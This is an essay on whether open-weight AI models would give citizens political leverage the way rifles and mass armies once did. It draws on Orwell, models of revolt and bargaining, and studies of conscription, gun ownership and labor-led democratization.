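# Why open AI models may not give citizens the leverage that rifles did

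## The comparison between rifles and open AI models

People who favor open AI models often compare them to rifles. In a common account of history, cheap firearms gave ordinary people some of the power that kings and nobles had kept to themselves. AI that anyone can download and run might do the same for people who would otherwise depend on a few large companies and governments. This rifle analogy drew new attention in the summer of 2026, when a US government order took one of the most capable AI models offline for almost three weeks and more than two hundred companies signed a letter defending open models. The underlying idea is much older than AI, and George Orwell stated it concisely in 1945.

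### Orwell's rule

About ten weeks after the bombing of Hiroshima, Orwell asked in *You and the Atom Bomb* how hard the bomb was to make, a practical question he thought the newspapers had neglected. According to earlier rumors, almost anybody would be able to build one once physicists had solved the problem. But President Truman's remarks suggested that the bomb was enormously expensive and that only three or four countries had the industry to produce it.

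Orwell thought this mattered because he believed that, generally but with exceptions, ages in which the dominant weapon is expensive or difficult to make tend to be ages of despotism. When the dominant weapon is cheap and simple, he wrote, "the common people have a chance." He classed tanks, battleships and bombing planes as inherently tyrannical weapons, and rifles, muskets, longbows and hand grenades as inherently democratic ones. He wrote that a simple weapon "gives claws to the weak," but only "so long as there is no answer to it."

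His main example was the musket, which worked fairly well and could be made almost anywhere. He credited that combination with the success of the American and French revolutions. The later breech-loading rifle was more complicated, but scores of countries could still make it, and it was cheap, easy to smuggle and used little ammunition. Boers, Bulgars, Moroccans and even Tibetans could therefore fight for their independence, sometimes successfully.

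Orwell's essay praises the rifle, but its outlook is gloomy. He thought the age of the rifle was over and that every later development in military technique had favored the state over the individual. Five states could wage war on the grand scale in 1939 and only three in 1945, and he thought the number might eventually fall to two. Rifles had not become more expensive, but governments had found an answer to them, which is why his proviso that there be no answer to the weapon matters as much as its cheapness. He thought the trend might be reversed only by the discovery of a weapon, or more broadly a method of fighting, that did not depend on huge concentrations of industrial plant. He did not assume the result would be good, since he thought an atomic bomb as cheap as a bicycle might have either ended the centralized police state or plunged the world back into barbarism.

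Orwell gave examples for the rule but no systematic evidence, and whether the history of firearms supports it is a separate question. The rule is appealing for AI because it turns a vague worry about power into checkable questions about what the technology costs, who can make it, and whether anyone can counter it.

### Open models, frontier models and compute

A language model like the one behind ChatGPT consists mostly of a very long list of numbers, called parameters or weights, which encode how strongly words are associated with each other. The developer trains the model by running it over vast amounts of text and adjusting the weights until its predictions improve. The finished weights can be stored in a file. A model is closed if the developer keeps this file on its own servers and lets customers send in questions. Some developers instead publish the file, so that anyone can download,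 run and modify the model, which is then called an open-weight model, or open model.

Open weights give users less than open source does. Lawfare, a site on law and security, noted that people who have the weights of Meta's Llama models can tinker with them but, without the training data, cannot retrain the underlying model to produce new weights. *Open vs. Closed* (Stanley, 2025), by Jay Stanley, a policy analyst at the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), treats openness as a scale. Stanley observed that Meta released Llama's weights and little else, while the Chinese company DeepSeek added detailed documentation and a permissive license but held back its data. Even partial openness lets outsiders alter a model in ways they could not with a closed one. For example, the search company Perplexity modified DeepSeek's R1 model to remove the censorship that the Chinese government requires,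 though Stanley was unsure how thorough such a repair can be.

A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given time, and users can usually reach it only through its developer. Open models trail the frontier by months. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, the machine-learning writer Raschka (2026) measured this lag by counting the days since a publicly available closed model first reached the open model's score on a common index. On December 3, 2026, the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind. The best American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. The research group Epoch AI, using its own index, put the average lag since January 2026 at four months. These delays are short, although Raschka cautions that the closed laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models.

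Training and running AI models takes compute, meaning chips and the power to run them, and a download does not include any. The chipmaker AMD (2026) described running Kimi K3, the predecessor of the current leader, on eight data-center chips. The model has about 2.8 trillion parameters in a file of 1.56 terabytes, roughly a hundred times the working memory of an ordinary laptop. Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, the public download page for the newer model, lists the same number of parameters. Smaller open models need far less compute. Stanley (2025) writes in *What's the Future of AI Language Models as a Decentralized Technology?* that by late 2024 a consumer laptop could run models as powerful as GPT-4, a frontier model of 2023. People disagree about how much the shortage of compute weakens the holder of an open model.

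### Muskets, gun rights and yeomen

Stanley applied Orwell's test to AI. When ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, he immediately thought it resembled a tank, because only a few giant companies had the expertise, data and money to build such a system. By August 2025, in *Many Are Focused on the Wrong Questions When it Comes to AI*, Stanley (2025) saw reasons to hope for something more like a musket. More developers could build models, open models could plausibly reach the top tier, and compressed versions did useful work on local machines. He argued that whom AI empowers matters more to ordinary people's freedom than the race between the United States and China.

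In Stanley's worst case, a handful of firms control the models that everyone uses. They can then filter what people learn, record what they ask, and refuse service to anyone they or a government dislike, much as credit card companies already block payments to some lawful businesses. In his better case, people can choose from a variety of models, many of them small enough to run at home, and skills such as programming or searching masses of government records spread beyond a small elite. Stanley does not think the technology alone determines the outcome. Photocopiers helped Soviet dissidents, but manufacturers can build in marks that trace a page to the machine that printed it. People may also choose not to use the freedom they have. Anyone can run an email server, but the great majority use Gmail or one of a few other large services.

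The gun-rights newsletter Open Source Defense came to the comparison from the other side, with a grievance about US government restrictions on AI models. On June 12, 2026, the government placed export controls on Anthropic's newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The order barred foreign nationals from using them, and Anthropic could not verify nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. It restored Fable 5 on July 1. The government had also asked OpenAI to limit its latest model to vetted partners, Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*.

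Open Source Defense's *AI is the frontier of the Second Amendment* treats the episode as a warning. Americans usually defend technological freedom under the First Amendment, which protects speech. The newsletter argues that as technology becomes more dangerous, the Second Amendment, which protects the right to bear arms, fits better because it embraces the idea that "dangerous technology should be decentralized" and that the good it does will take care of the bad. It would extend that thinking to the rights to create, sell, buy and possess AI. The newsletter was criticizing closed models whose makers had given in to the government. A reader drew the lesson for open models in a comment, arguing that defenders of encryption had won their fight with the state mainly because nobody could stop encryption, and that defenders of locally run models might win in the same way.

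Scott Alexander's version of the comparison is about property. In *Open Questions On Open Weights*, published in Astral Codex Ten in August 2026, he wrote that open weights are the only way an AI can truly belong to its user, since a company that rents out a closed model can set the terms and change them. If the economy comes to depend on AI, that could determine whether people live as "free yeomen," like farmers who own their land, or as "corporate serfs," like laborers bound to someone else's. He also reported the slogan, adapted from the gun debate, that when AI is outlawed only outlaws will have AI. Alexander calls himself neutral on open models, doubts that open weights will last, and thinks there are other routes to the yeoman's position, though "fewer and harder" ones.

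### The industry letter and Anthropic's reply

By July 2026, US officials were reportedly considering banning American companies from using Chinese open models. On July 24, a group of technology firms responded with an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The first signatories were Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and 22 others. Constantin (2026), in *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*, noted that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were absent. OpenAI and Google signed later, and by early August Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 companies as signatories.

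The signatories argued that open weights let businesses and universities build on advanced models without training their own, keep the gains of AI from concentrating in a few hands, and free customers from dependence on a single supplier. They conceded that a developer loses control of weights once it releases them and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. They answered that attackers will have advanced AI in any case, so defenders need comparable models. The signatories mostly promised customers control over vendors, and their letter hardly mentions the citizen facing a government, who is at the center of Orwell's essay.

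Anthropic replied three days later in a statement by its chief executive, Dario Amodei. He denied that the company had ever advocated a ban, called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good, and agreed with the signatories about access, customer control and, for some uses, competition. He disagreed about defense because he thought that, especially in biology, a capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly while the countermeasures took years. He wanted mandatory safety testing for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. A speaker in Peace Magazine's *Shall We Democratize AI?* used the gun comparison to make a similar point, saying "You just cannot have everybody with guns."

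Amodei's greatest fear, however, was that an authoritarian government would build the most powerful models and use them for permanent military superiority or deep repression of its own people. He suggested that the most dangerous model might be one that developers train in secret and give only to an army for its drones and a security ministry for its surveillance. He wrote that this danger does not depend on whether anyone publishes model weights.

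### The argument and the objection to it

None of these writers sets out the rifle analogy step by step. Put as strongly as their texts allow, it runs like this:

1. When the technology that decides conflicts is cheap and widely held, and the powerful have no answer to it, ordinary people can resist domination and so win a share of power.
2. Advanced AI is becoming such a technology, because more and more economic, political and military capacity will depend on it.
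3. Open release makes capable AI cheap to obtain and impossible to recall.
4. Open models stay close enough to the frontier that the owners of the best closed models have no decisive answer to them.
5. Open release will therefore give ordinary people a share of power that they would lack if a few companies and governments held all the capable models.

The claim that nobody can recall released weights is the firmest part of the comparison, since Amodei and the letter's signatories both accept it. Orwell's rule is about how cheaply a weapon can be made, and a great many workshops could make a musket. Very few organizations can train a frontier model, so an open model is costly to make, like a battleship, but almost free to copy. Alexander noted in a footnote in Astral Codex Ten that people who hold an open model can use it but cannot improve on it. They depend on someone continuing to release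 new ones. How much a lag of three to six months behind the frontier matters in a conflict depends on how much a stronger model can do in that time and on how many copies each side can run.

Some critics fear that open AI models would give too much power to individuals, such as hackers or people who make viruses at home, but another objection is that the models would give citizens too little. According to this objection, common people gained power in the age of the rifle because rulers needed large numbers of them. A state that wanted a hundred thousand rifles in the field had to find a hundred thousand people to carry them, and many more to grow the food, make the cartridges and pay the taxes. An AI system may need neither soldiers nor the workers who support them. If labor substitution, the replacement of human work by machines, goes so far that production no longer needs the people who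 did it, and the same happens in armies and police forces, then rulers could do without their citizens, and having open models at home would not make those citizens any more necessary.

This argument challenges the first premise as much as any claim about AI. Cheap weapons and popular power may have gone together, but on this view the need for people connected them. "Empower" can mean giving citizens either leverage or protection. Leverage is the loss that citizens can credibly impose on rulers or employers by resisting or withdrawing their cooperation, and so the concessions they can win. Protection is what citizens can secure for themselves without anyone's consent, whether or not it gives them leverage.

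The shutdown of June 2026 shows how an open model can protect its user. Someone running one on their own hardware that month would have kept it, whatever Washington ordered and whatever Anthropic did to comply. But if that person had switched the model off in protest, no official would have lost anything. Striking dockworkers are in nearly the opposite position, since they can close a port and force an employer to bargain but may have little to live on while they do it. A rifle could offer some protection and some leverage. A farmer could guard a house with one, and a government that wanted riflemen had to persuade or compel the farmer to serve.

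Much of what the advocates promise is protection, including Stanley's private queries and uncensored answers and most of the independence of Alexander's yeoman. People who have only protection keep what they have until someone stronger decides to take it. Leverage lets them give that stronger party a reason to leave them alone or offer them terms. Orwell's claws are a form of leverage because they can hurt whoever attempts domination. Evidence that open models provide privacy or independence therefore does not show that they provide bargaining power.

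## How rifles and mass armies gave ordinary people political weight

Ordinary men with rifles could gain leverage over a ruler in two ways. They could threaten to revolt together, or they could serve as soldiers, whom the ruler needed in large numbers and who might fight badly unless they got something in return. The rifle analogy conflates these two kinds of leverage. Rebels need their own weapons, whereas soldiers usually get weapons from the state and have leverage because the ruler needs them to fight willingly.

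### When a revolt is worth attempting

The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson developed the best-known model of revolt as a source of political rights. Their paper *A Theory of Political Transitions* (1999) starts from a society in which a rich elite controls the government. The poor majority cannot vote, but it can threaten unrest or revolution, and the threat may force the elite to democratize.

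A simple version appears in Acemoglu's lecture slides *Institutional Change, Democratization and Persistence* (2026). The elite gets a share θ of all income, and the citizens get 1 − θ. A revolt permanently destroys a share μ of the country's output, after which the citizens divide the remaining 1 − μ and the elite gets nothing. The citizens therefore gain from a revolt if 1 − μ is larger than 1 − θ, or equivalently if θ is larger than μ. An elite that takes 60 percent of income has reason to worry about any revolt that would destroy less than 60 percent of output.

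Acemoglu assumes that every revolt succeeds. Real revolts often fail, and weapons matter largely because they change the odds, so it helps to add a chance of success, p. If a failed revolt leaves the citizens with nothing, they can expect p(1 − μ) from trying, and their threat is credible when

p(1 − μ) > 1 − θ.

Suppose the elite takes 60 percent of income (θ = 0.6), a revolt would destroy 30 percent of output (μ = 0.3), and it would succeed seven times in ten (p = 0.7). The citizens can then expect 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 of the original output if they revolt, compared with 0.40 if they don't, so their threat to revolt is credible. To prevent a revolt, the elite has to give them the difference, 9 percent of output a year.

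Better weapons for ordinary people raise p. With these values of θ and μ, the threat of revolt becomes credible once p passes about 0.57. Citizens with pitchforks who would win only half the time can expect 0.35 from revolting, less than the 0.40 they already have, so they don't revolt and the elite need not concede anything. If muskets raise p to 0.7, they can extract the 9 percent, and at 0.8 they can extract 16 percent, in both cases without fighting. When the government acquires better weapons, p falls again, and so do the concessions. This fits Orwell's proviso that a simple weapon helps the weak only while nobody has an answer to it. A weapon can also be too destructive to give citizens leverage. If it lets rebels win eight times in ten but wrecks half the economy, they can expect 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40, no more than they already have.

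This explains why an elite might pay citizens, but not why it would give up power. Acemoglu's answer is that citizens can organize only at certain times, so the threat doesn't last. The elite can promise money while citizens are organized and stop paying once they disperse. In 1381, for example, English rebels marched into London and Richard II granted them charters abolishing serfdom. He revoked the charters within weeks, after the rebels had dispersed.

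The problem can be severe even under moderate assumptions. Suppose that the citizens can threaten a revolt in only one year out of ten, and that they value next year's income at 95 percent of this year's. If the elite pays only in the threatening years, it must pay about 62 percent of output in each of them to match the value of paying 9 percent every year. That is more than the elite's entire share. The citizens understand this and will revolt unless they get something more durable. The vote is more durable because it lets them set taxes in the quiet years too, which in Acemoglu's terms turns their temporary power to revolt into lasting legal power.

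The model's weak point is that it treats the poor as one person. Apolte (2010), in *Why is there no Revolution in North-Korea?*, objected that a revolt that would benefit a whole class may never happen, because each member gains from its success whether or not he takes part, but only participants risk being shot. On this view, θ > μ is at most a necessary condition for revolt. Apolte doubted even that, because any group that expects to benefit may revolt, however equal incomes are. Acemoglu partly accounts for the problem by letting μ vary with how well citizens can organize, but he does not explain how they organize.

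One way to get people to join a revolt is to reserve the spoils for those who take part. But the more rebels a revolt needs, the smaller each one's share, so Apolte concluded that this works only when a fairly small part of the population is enough to win. This complicates the rifle analogy, because a weapon that lets a small band seize the state may produce a new elite, while one that works only in the hands of millions still leaves the problem of getting millions to turn out.

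### Private guns and freedom

If armed citizens restrain their governments, countries with more guns in private hands should tend to be freer. In *Is there a Relationship between Guns and Freedom?*, Kopel, Moody and Nemerov (2008) looked for this pattern in 59 countries by comparing the Small Arms Survey's estimates of guns per person with ratings of political rights, civil liberties, corruption, economic freedom and prosperity. Countries with more guns had less corruption and more economic freedom. But according to a Cato Institute article, the researchers also reported that the relationship was pronounced only among the countries with the most guns, and that countries in the middle and at the bottom did not differ. The columnist Doug Bandow, writing favorably about the study, acknowledged that freedom can itself lead to more gun ownership.

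In *Policy Analysis without Causal Identification*, the political scientist Tom Pepinsky (2012) used a larger sample, of more than 150 countries, to compare gun ownership with how free people were from state terror, such as political imprisonment and killings. Before he accounted for income and whether the country was a democracy, a country with 2.7 times as many guns per person as another scored about 0.17 points better on a five-point scale based on Amnesty International reports. The difference vanished once he accounted for both, and the same happened with a scale based on US State Department reports and with a measure of civil liberties. He concluded that Americans owe their relative safety from such abuses to wealth and democracy, not to their freedom to own guns.

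Pepinsky's friend Matt Glassman, whose defense of gun ownership had prompted the analysis, replied that guns might help keep a country democratic, in which case a comparison that holds democracy constant would miss some of their effect. Pepinsky agreed that there was no easy way around this and presented his results only as a reason to be less confident that guns protect against tyranny. That seems about right, because these comparisons cannot rule out an effect of private guns, but anyone who believes the effect is large has to explain why it is so hard to see.

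Evidence from individual countries gives little support to the idea that armed citizens bring about democracy. Tunisia had the lowest rate of civilian gun ownership in the world in 2007, at one gun per thousand people, according to the Small Arms Survey. Yet ThinkProgress, a left-leaning news site, found that Tunisia's democracy scores improved more than any other country's over the following decade, though its president has since undone much of that progress. *Tearing at the Seams?* (von Knebel 2026), a review of explanations for the rise of democracy, reports that Libya had more than 15 guns per hundred people under Muammar Gaddafi. Overthrowing him still took NATO air power. Von Knebel takes seriously the reply that armed citizens need not be able to win, because the threat of a rebellion that is hard to put down may be enough to deter rulers. He still thinks it unlikely that rulers' fear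 of an armed population was the main force behind modern democracy.

The best evidence that revolt wins rights comes from research on governments' weapons. Jacob Gerner Hariri and Asger Mose Wingender traced the spread of 29 types of weapon, from small arms to combat helicopters, through all independent states between 1820 and 2010 (University of Copenhagen, *Modern arms technologies help autocratic rulers stay in power*). Hariri and Wingender (2023) found that popular uprisings contributed to two out of three successful democratizations in that period, but that rulers suppressed many other uprisings. An autocracy with the most advanced arms was about 1.3 percentage points less likely to become democratic in any given year than one with the least advanced. If that gap lasted fifty years, the poorly armed autocracy would be about half as likely as the well-armed one to remain an autocracy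 throughout.

This result fits the revolt condition well, since p is lower when rulers are better armed. It is weaker evidence about rifles in private homes, because Hariri and Wingender measured the ruler's firepower, and an uprising can consist of unarmed crowds and strikes. Their work supports Orwell's pessimism about tanks and bombing planes more than his hopes for the musket.

Orwell also listed the longbow as a democratic weapon, but its history in England does not support him. English kings ordered ordinary men to practice archery, and those archers helped defeat the armored nobility of France at Crécy in 1346 and Agincourt in 1415. Yet in 1430 Parliament restricted the county vote to men with freehold land worth at least forty shillings a year. The pike is a slightly better example. Swiss foot soldiers used this simple weapon, little more than a long pointed pole, to defeat mounted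 knights during the same centuries that several rural Swiss cantons governed themselves through open-air assemblies. But the Swiss also hired themselves out to the kings of France, and pikemen filled the armies of the Spanish Habsburgs without gaining any say in how Spain was run.

Longbows and pikes were cheap, simple and for a time dominant, but in most places they did not give common people a lasting share of power, possibly because medieval kings needed relatively few of those people to fight. Henry V, for example, had fewer than ten thousand men at Agincourt.

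### Votes in exchange for soldiers

Scholars have long argued that ordinary people's political weight depends on how many of them a state needs for war. Max Weber wrote that "the basis of democratization is everywhere purely military in character," because communities that needed the cooperation of the masses gave them arms, and with arms, political power. The sociologist Stanislav Andreski measured this dependence with the military participation ratio, the share of a society's population that it uses for war. He argued that a higher ratio tends to reduce the differences between social ranks, since rulers must offer more to the people they depend on. His examples include the early Roman Republic and the warring kingdoms of ancient China (Ticchi and Vindigni, 2008, *War and Endogenous Democracy*).

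Andreski's ratio does not explain why a ruler would reward soldiers with the vote instead of using money or threats. The economists Ticchi and Vindigni built a model to answer this. In it, an elite rules a country that may have to fight an outside enemy with a mass army. The elite wins only if enough conscripts fight hard, but they have reason to hold back, and officers cannot fully observe who does. To motivate them, the elite can offer a share of its income or the vote. It would rather share income, but it would have to keep that promise every year, including the safe years when no war is in sight and it is most tempted to stop paying. It has to keep a promise of the vote only once, soon after the war, when another war still seems likely and it still needs an army that will fight.

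In this model, the elite's choice depends on how much it would lose in a defeat. If it would lose little, it makes no concession and accepts the risk. If defeat would be ruinous, the elite fears an unwilling army so much that soldiers believe its promise of income, so it pays them and keeps its political power. In between, the elite wants to win but soldiers wouldn't trust a promise of money, so it gives them the vote. The soldiers' leverage comes only from their ability to withhold effort, since they never threaten to overthrow anyone.

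Ticchi and Vindigni point to the timing of reform. Between 1914 and 1918 Britain mobilized 13 percent of its population, and Germany and France about 20 percent. Austria and Germany introduced universal suffrage in 1918 and 1919, Britain removed its last restrictions on male voters in 1918, and France and Italy adopted universal suffrage in 1946. But their list also includes Denmark, Norway, Sweden and the Netherlands, which weakens the evidence because all four introduced universal suffrage in those same years and were neutral in the First World War.

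Political scientists at Lund University ran a more careful test that set the two channels against each other in *The Martial Origins of Democracy* (Ingesson, Lindberg and colleagues, 2018). They reasoned that if governments give the vote in return for service, conscription should lead to wider male suffrage, especially during wars, when service is most dangerous. If governments instead act out of fear of armed men, conscription should lead to democratic reform of every kind, especially just after a war, when soldiers come home and no longer have a foreign enemy to fight.

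For the first prediction they used 1,371 country-years between 1817 and 2000 in which some men still lacked the vote. There were 47 extensions of male suffrage, from Portugal in 1834 to Brazil in 1985. They controlled for income, growth, urbanization, rural inequality and dependence on oil and minerals, and obtained these estimates:

| Situation | Chance of a male suffrage extension in a given year |
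|---|---|
| No conscription, in peace or war | about 1.5% |
| Conscription in peacetime | 2.3% |
| Conscription in wartime | 11.9% |

Only the last figure differs reliably from the others. Conscription by itself made no clear difference. The researchers also found no effect on female suffrage, which conscripting men should not have changed. That makes it less likely that a general wave of reform produced both conscription and voting rights.

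The second prediction failed. Across 6,317 country-years of authoritarian rule, conscription had no discernible relationship with transitions to democracy, either in general or after a war. This also counts against the armed-citizen story, though less directly. Returning conscripts have training, comrades and often weapons, so they can threaten a government much more easily than gun owners scattered among their homes can. If even the conscripts' return had no visible effect on democratization, private gun ownership probably has little effect either.

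Canada's government clearly exchanged votes for military service in 1917. It needed conscripts for an unpopular war and, with little regard for who else might deserve the vote, gave it to every serving member of the armed forces, including Indigenous soldiers, men under 21 and women who served as nurses.

### Conscripts who stayed subjects

The obvious objection is that universal conscription did not make Prussia or Russia a democracy. Prussia introduced it in 1813, earlier than any other great power except for a brief French experiment, and Russia followed in 1874. Ticchi and Vindigni note that the Prussian monarchy formed a highly effective mass army mainly by making social and economic concessions, with only marginal political reforms. Russia had no elected national parliament until a revolution forced the tsar to accept one in 1905, and he soon narrowed the right to vote for it.

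Ingesson and colleagues count Germany as a success for the theory, because Bismarck gave all men over 25 the vote in 1871, straight after a war that conscripts had won. Ticchi and Vindigni say Germany built a welfare state in place of democracy. Both descriptions are accurate. German men could vote for the imperial parliament, but the chancellor answered to the emperor, and Prussia's three-class voting system, which sorted voters by taxes paid, favored the rich until 1918. A government that needs willing soldiers can give them a vote and still control most of what the vote might decide. This may be why Ingesson and colleagues found a link with suffrage but none with democracy as a whole.

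Ticchi and Vindigni's model can explain Prussia if the outside threat was so heavy that people believed the state's promises of material reward. That is plausible, but nobody measured the threat in advance, and a theory that predicts votes at a middling level of danger and pensions at a high one can fit many outcomes. Russia may have a simpler explanation. A state that punishes deserters harshly enough can fill an army with men who have little choice, and it may decide that mediocre effort from many peasants is enough. That calculation failed in 1917, when soldiers in the capital joined the crowds they had been ordered to disperse. The monarchy fell within days, but Russia was a dictatorship again before the end of the year.

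The evidence moderately favors the view that ordinary people gained the vote in exchange for military service, rather than because armed citizens posed a threat. The effect in the Lund study is large and holds up under several checks, but it is based on only 47 events, concerns only the male vote, and appears only during wars. There is hardly any good evidence that private gun ownership affects freedom. Mass uprisings accompanied most successful democratizations, but weapons kept at home do not seem to be the reason those uprisings succeeded.

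### How long rulers needed mass armies

If military service won people political rights, it matters when and why states needed so many soldiers. *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage, 2012) gives figures for the armies of thirteen great powers between 1600 and 2000, including 443 country-years of war. In the seventeenth, eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, these states had an average of 1.6 to 1.8 percent of their population under arms when at war. The average rose to 3.4 percent in the twentieth century, and the share was far higher during the world wars.

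Onorato and colleagues found that armies jumped in size after 1859, the year France first used railways on a large scale in war. Great-power armies in wartime were then about two million men larger on average, and the share of the population in uniform rose by about two percentage points. They found no general jump after 1789, although historians often date the mass army to the French Revolution, which called the whole nation to arms in 1793. They attribute the later jump mostly to better food supply. Before railways, an army lived off the land it marched through, and one of a million men would soon have starved. Trains could feed an army that large, and the telegraph let its generals command it.

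Breech-loading rifles are secondary in this account. They increased the value of a large army, but no state could have kept millions of riflemen in the field without railways. Political gains owed more to the number of people needed to fight a war than to the rifle, but the two effects are easy to confuse because cheap rifles and mass armies flourished at the same time.

Even then, rulers tried to avoid depending on their own subjects. Sweden's forces in 1632 equaled 19 percent of its population, by far the highest figure of the century, but this overstates its reliance on Swedes because so many of the soldiers were foreigners. The Dutch Republic recruited perhaps half its army abroad. A state with enough money and a supply of mercenaries could fight a big war without needing much from its people except taxes.

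Democratic great powers put a larger share of their people into uniform than other great powers did, by a little over one percentage point in the fuller estimates. This is consistent with people serving more willingly when they have rights, but it may also mean that states needing more soldiers became more democratic.

The mass army declined with the spread of missiles and precision weapons, which could deliver explosives from far away. After 1970, the share of the population that great powers mobilized in wartime fell by about two percentage points, roughly back to its level before 1859. The researchers are cautious about this finding because great powers fought few wars after 1970 and because their results depend a good deal on the two world wars. But the decline itself is hard to dispute. The United States ended its draft in 1973, and Britain had done so more than a decade earlier. Any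 further drop in the need for soldiers caused by machines would add to a decline that began half a century ago, when most citizens in rich countries already mattered to their governments chiefly as workers and taxpayers.

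## How needed labor becomes bargaining power

Workers can gain leverage without weapons or war. Employers sell the goods they produce, and the government taxes the resulting wages and profits. A strike stops both the goods and the tax revenue, so the employer or the government may concede something to get the workers back. Belgian workers won the vote this way in April 1893. After parliament voted down universal male suffrage, the Workers' Party called a general strike. Within about a week, parliament gave every man over 25 a vote, though it gave some wealthier and better-educated men two or three.

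A strike like this works only if the employer cannot easily replace the strikers, enough of them stop work at the same time, and they can live without wages for longer than the employer can stand the losses. The 1981 strike by US air traffic controllers did not meet the first condition. A stoppage by their union's members could have grounded much of the country's air traffic, but the government kept a large share of flights going with supervisors, military controllers and staff who had not joined the strike. President Reagan fired more than 11,000 strikers.

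In *Working-Class Power, Capitalist-Class Interests, and Class Compromise*, the sociologist Erik Olin Wright (2000) distinguished two sources of workers' power. Structural power comes simply from workers' place in the economy, for instance when labor is scarce or when a group works at a strategic point in a key industry. Associational power comes from their organizations, such as unions, parties and works councils. Workers who are hard to replace have structural power, but they need associational power to stop work together. Holding out can depend on either, since workers in a tight labor market may have savings and a union may have a strike fund. The controllers had strong associational power but less structural power than they thought.

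Structural power can help workers even if they never strike. An employer who cannot watch everyone may pay more than the going rate so that workers have something to lose by slacking. Conscripts had similar leverage over the state.

Wright also described two kinds of compromise between workers and employers. In one, each side can hurt the other but not defeat it, so they agree to stop fighting. In the other, both gain from cooperating. He argued that stronger unions hurt employers at first but begin to help them beyond some point, for example by organizing training or by making workers secure enough to accept new technology. If he is right, workers owe some of their gains to their usefulness as partners rather than to any threat. Labor substitution would undermine those gains too, because an employer with no workers would not need a union's help to train them.

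### A bargain between an owner and a workforce

Suppose an owner and a workforce can produce 100 a year together, but neither can produce anything alone. A simple bargaining rule, which follows from a solution the mathematician John Nash proposed in 1950, gives each side what it would have without a deal (its outside option) plus half of what cooperation adds. Both outside options are zero here, so each side gets 50. If work stops for a year, the owner loses 50.

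Now suppose that AI lets the owner produce 95 without the workforce. Cooperation adds only 5, so the workforce gets 2.5 and the owner gets 97.5. If the workers stop, the owner falls back to 95 and loses 2.5. The workers may be just as skilled, united and determined as before, but they have lost 95 percent of their leverage.

More generally, if the two sides produce J together and the owner can produce A alone, the workforce gets (J − A)/2. (This assumes that the workforce can produce nothing by itself. An outside option of its own, which an open model might provide, would raise its share.) With J fixed at 100, the results are:

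| Owner's output without the workforce | Workforce gets | Owner gets | Cost of a stoppage to the owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 50 | 25 | 75 | 25 |
| 80 | 10 | 90 | 10 |
| 95 | 2.5 | 97.5 | 2.5 |

Workers therefore lose leverage long before the last job disappears. Once an owner can do half the work with machines, workers can win only half as much by striking.

The even split is a simplifying assumption. Workers with no savings would probably settle for less than half, and a very strong union might get more. But no union could get more than J − A, because the owner would then do better alone. If the owner can make 95 alone, that limit is 5.

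The example holds total output at 100, though AI might raise it a great deal. Suppose the two sides could produce 2,000 together and the owner could produce 1,900 alone. The workforce would still add 100 and again get 50, leaving it as well off as it was before AI. But the owner would now have 1,950. If workers withdrew their labor, the owner would lose 50 of that, which is an annoyance, whereas before AI the owner would have lost all 50 and been ruined. Workers could therefore keep their standard of living while losing most of their leverage.

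The first case also illustrates why workers organize. Suppose it has 100 workers, and that if one quits, the others cover most of the work and output falls by only 0.4. A worker who bargains alone can expect half of that, or 0.2. If all 100 bargain alone, they get about 20 in total, whereas they could get 50 by bargaining together. Their structural power is the same either way, but without associational power they cannot use most of it.

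A government that taxes output has a similar stake. If it takes a fifth of an output of 100, a complete stoppage costs it 20 when the owner can produce nothing without the workers, and 1 when the owner can produce 95 alone. This assumes that the government can tax the owner's machines as easily as it taxed wages. Some governments that live on oil revenue already depend very little on what their people earn.

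### Which protests bring democracy

The example is about income, so it does not show that workers can win political rights in the same way. The best evidence that they can comes from a comparison of protest movements. In *Who Revolts?*, Dahlum, Knutsen and Wig (2019) collected data on opposition movements around the world from 1900 to 2006 and recorded which social group dominated each one, such as industrial workers, the urban middle classes, peasants, or an ethnic or religious group. They then looked at whether democracy followed, comparing each kind of movement with the others and with situations without organized mass opposition.

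Movements dominated by industrial workers had the strongest link with democracy, and this result held when Dahlum and colleagues accounted for other plausible explanations. The evidence for middle-class movements was mixed. Both kinds of urban movement had a stronger link with democracy in more urban societies and in more recent decades. Movements made up almost entirely of peasants rarely led to democratic reform.

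*We checked 100 years of protests in 150 countries* (2019), the three political scientists' summary of this research, contrasts two uprisings of the Arab Spring. The coalition that helped Tunisia through its transition included organized labor. Egypt's movement drew mainly on urban middle-class professionals, and the country returned to autocracy. Few Tunisians owned guns, so whatever power the protesters had came from something else, though comparing two countries proves little.

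These findings do not isolate the effect of withheld work. Dahlum and colleagues explain the workers' success by their motives and their ability to coordinate through unions, international labor networks and social democratic parties, which is mostly associational power. The peasants' record supports this reading. Agrarian states could not have survived without peasants' work, but peasants lived scattered across the countryside and seldom had lasting organizations. They may also have wanted land more than elections. Workers may also join in large numbers when a government already looks weak. If so, their presence would partly be a sign of coming success rather than its cause.

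Butcher and Svensson (2016) argued in *Manufacturing Dissent* that nonviolent resistance is easier when protesters belong to large social networks on which the state depends economically, and that organized labor creates such networks. Using global data on when violent and nonviolent campaigns began between 1960 and 2006, they found that nonviolent campaigns were more likely to begin in countries where manufacturing made up a larger share of GDP. They also used data on major protests in Africa between 1990 and 2009. Peace Science Digest's summary of the research reports that in Africa even a slight increase in manufacturing raised the likelihood of nonviolent resistance by roughly 15 percent, but it doesn't give the size of that increase.

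Butcher and Svensson measured what factories produced, not how many people they employed, although people sometimes take the result as a finding about factory workers. For most of the period, output and employment went together. A country full of automated factories would score just as high on their measure, but if their explanation is correct, it should have fewer campaigns, because the networks of workers would be gone. They could not test this with their data. They also studied whether campaigns began, and many that begin do not succeed.

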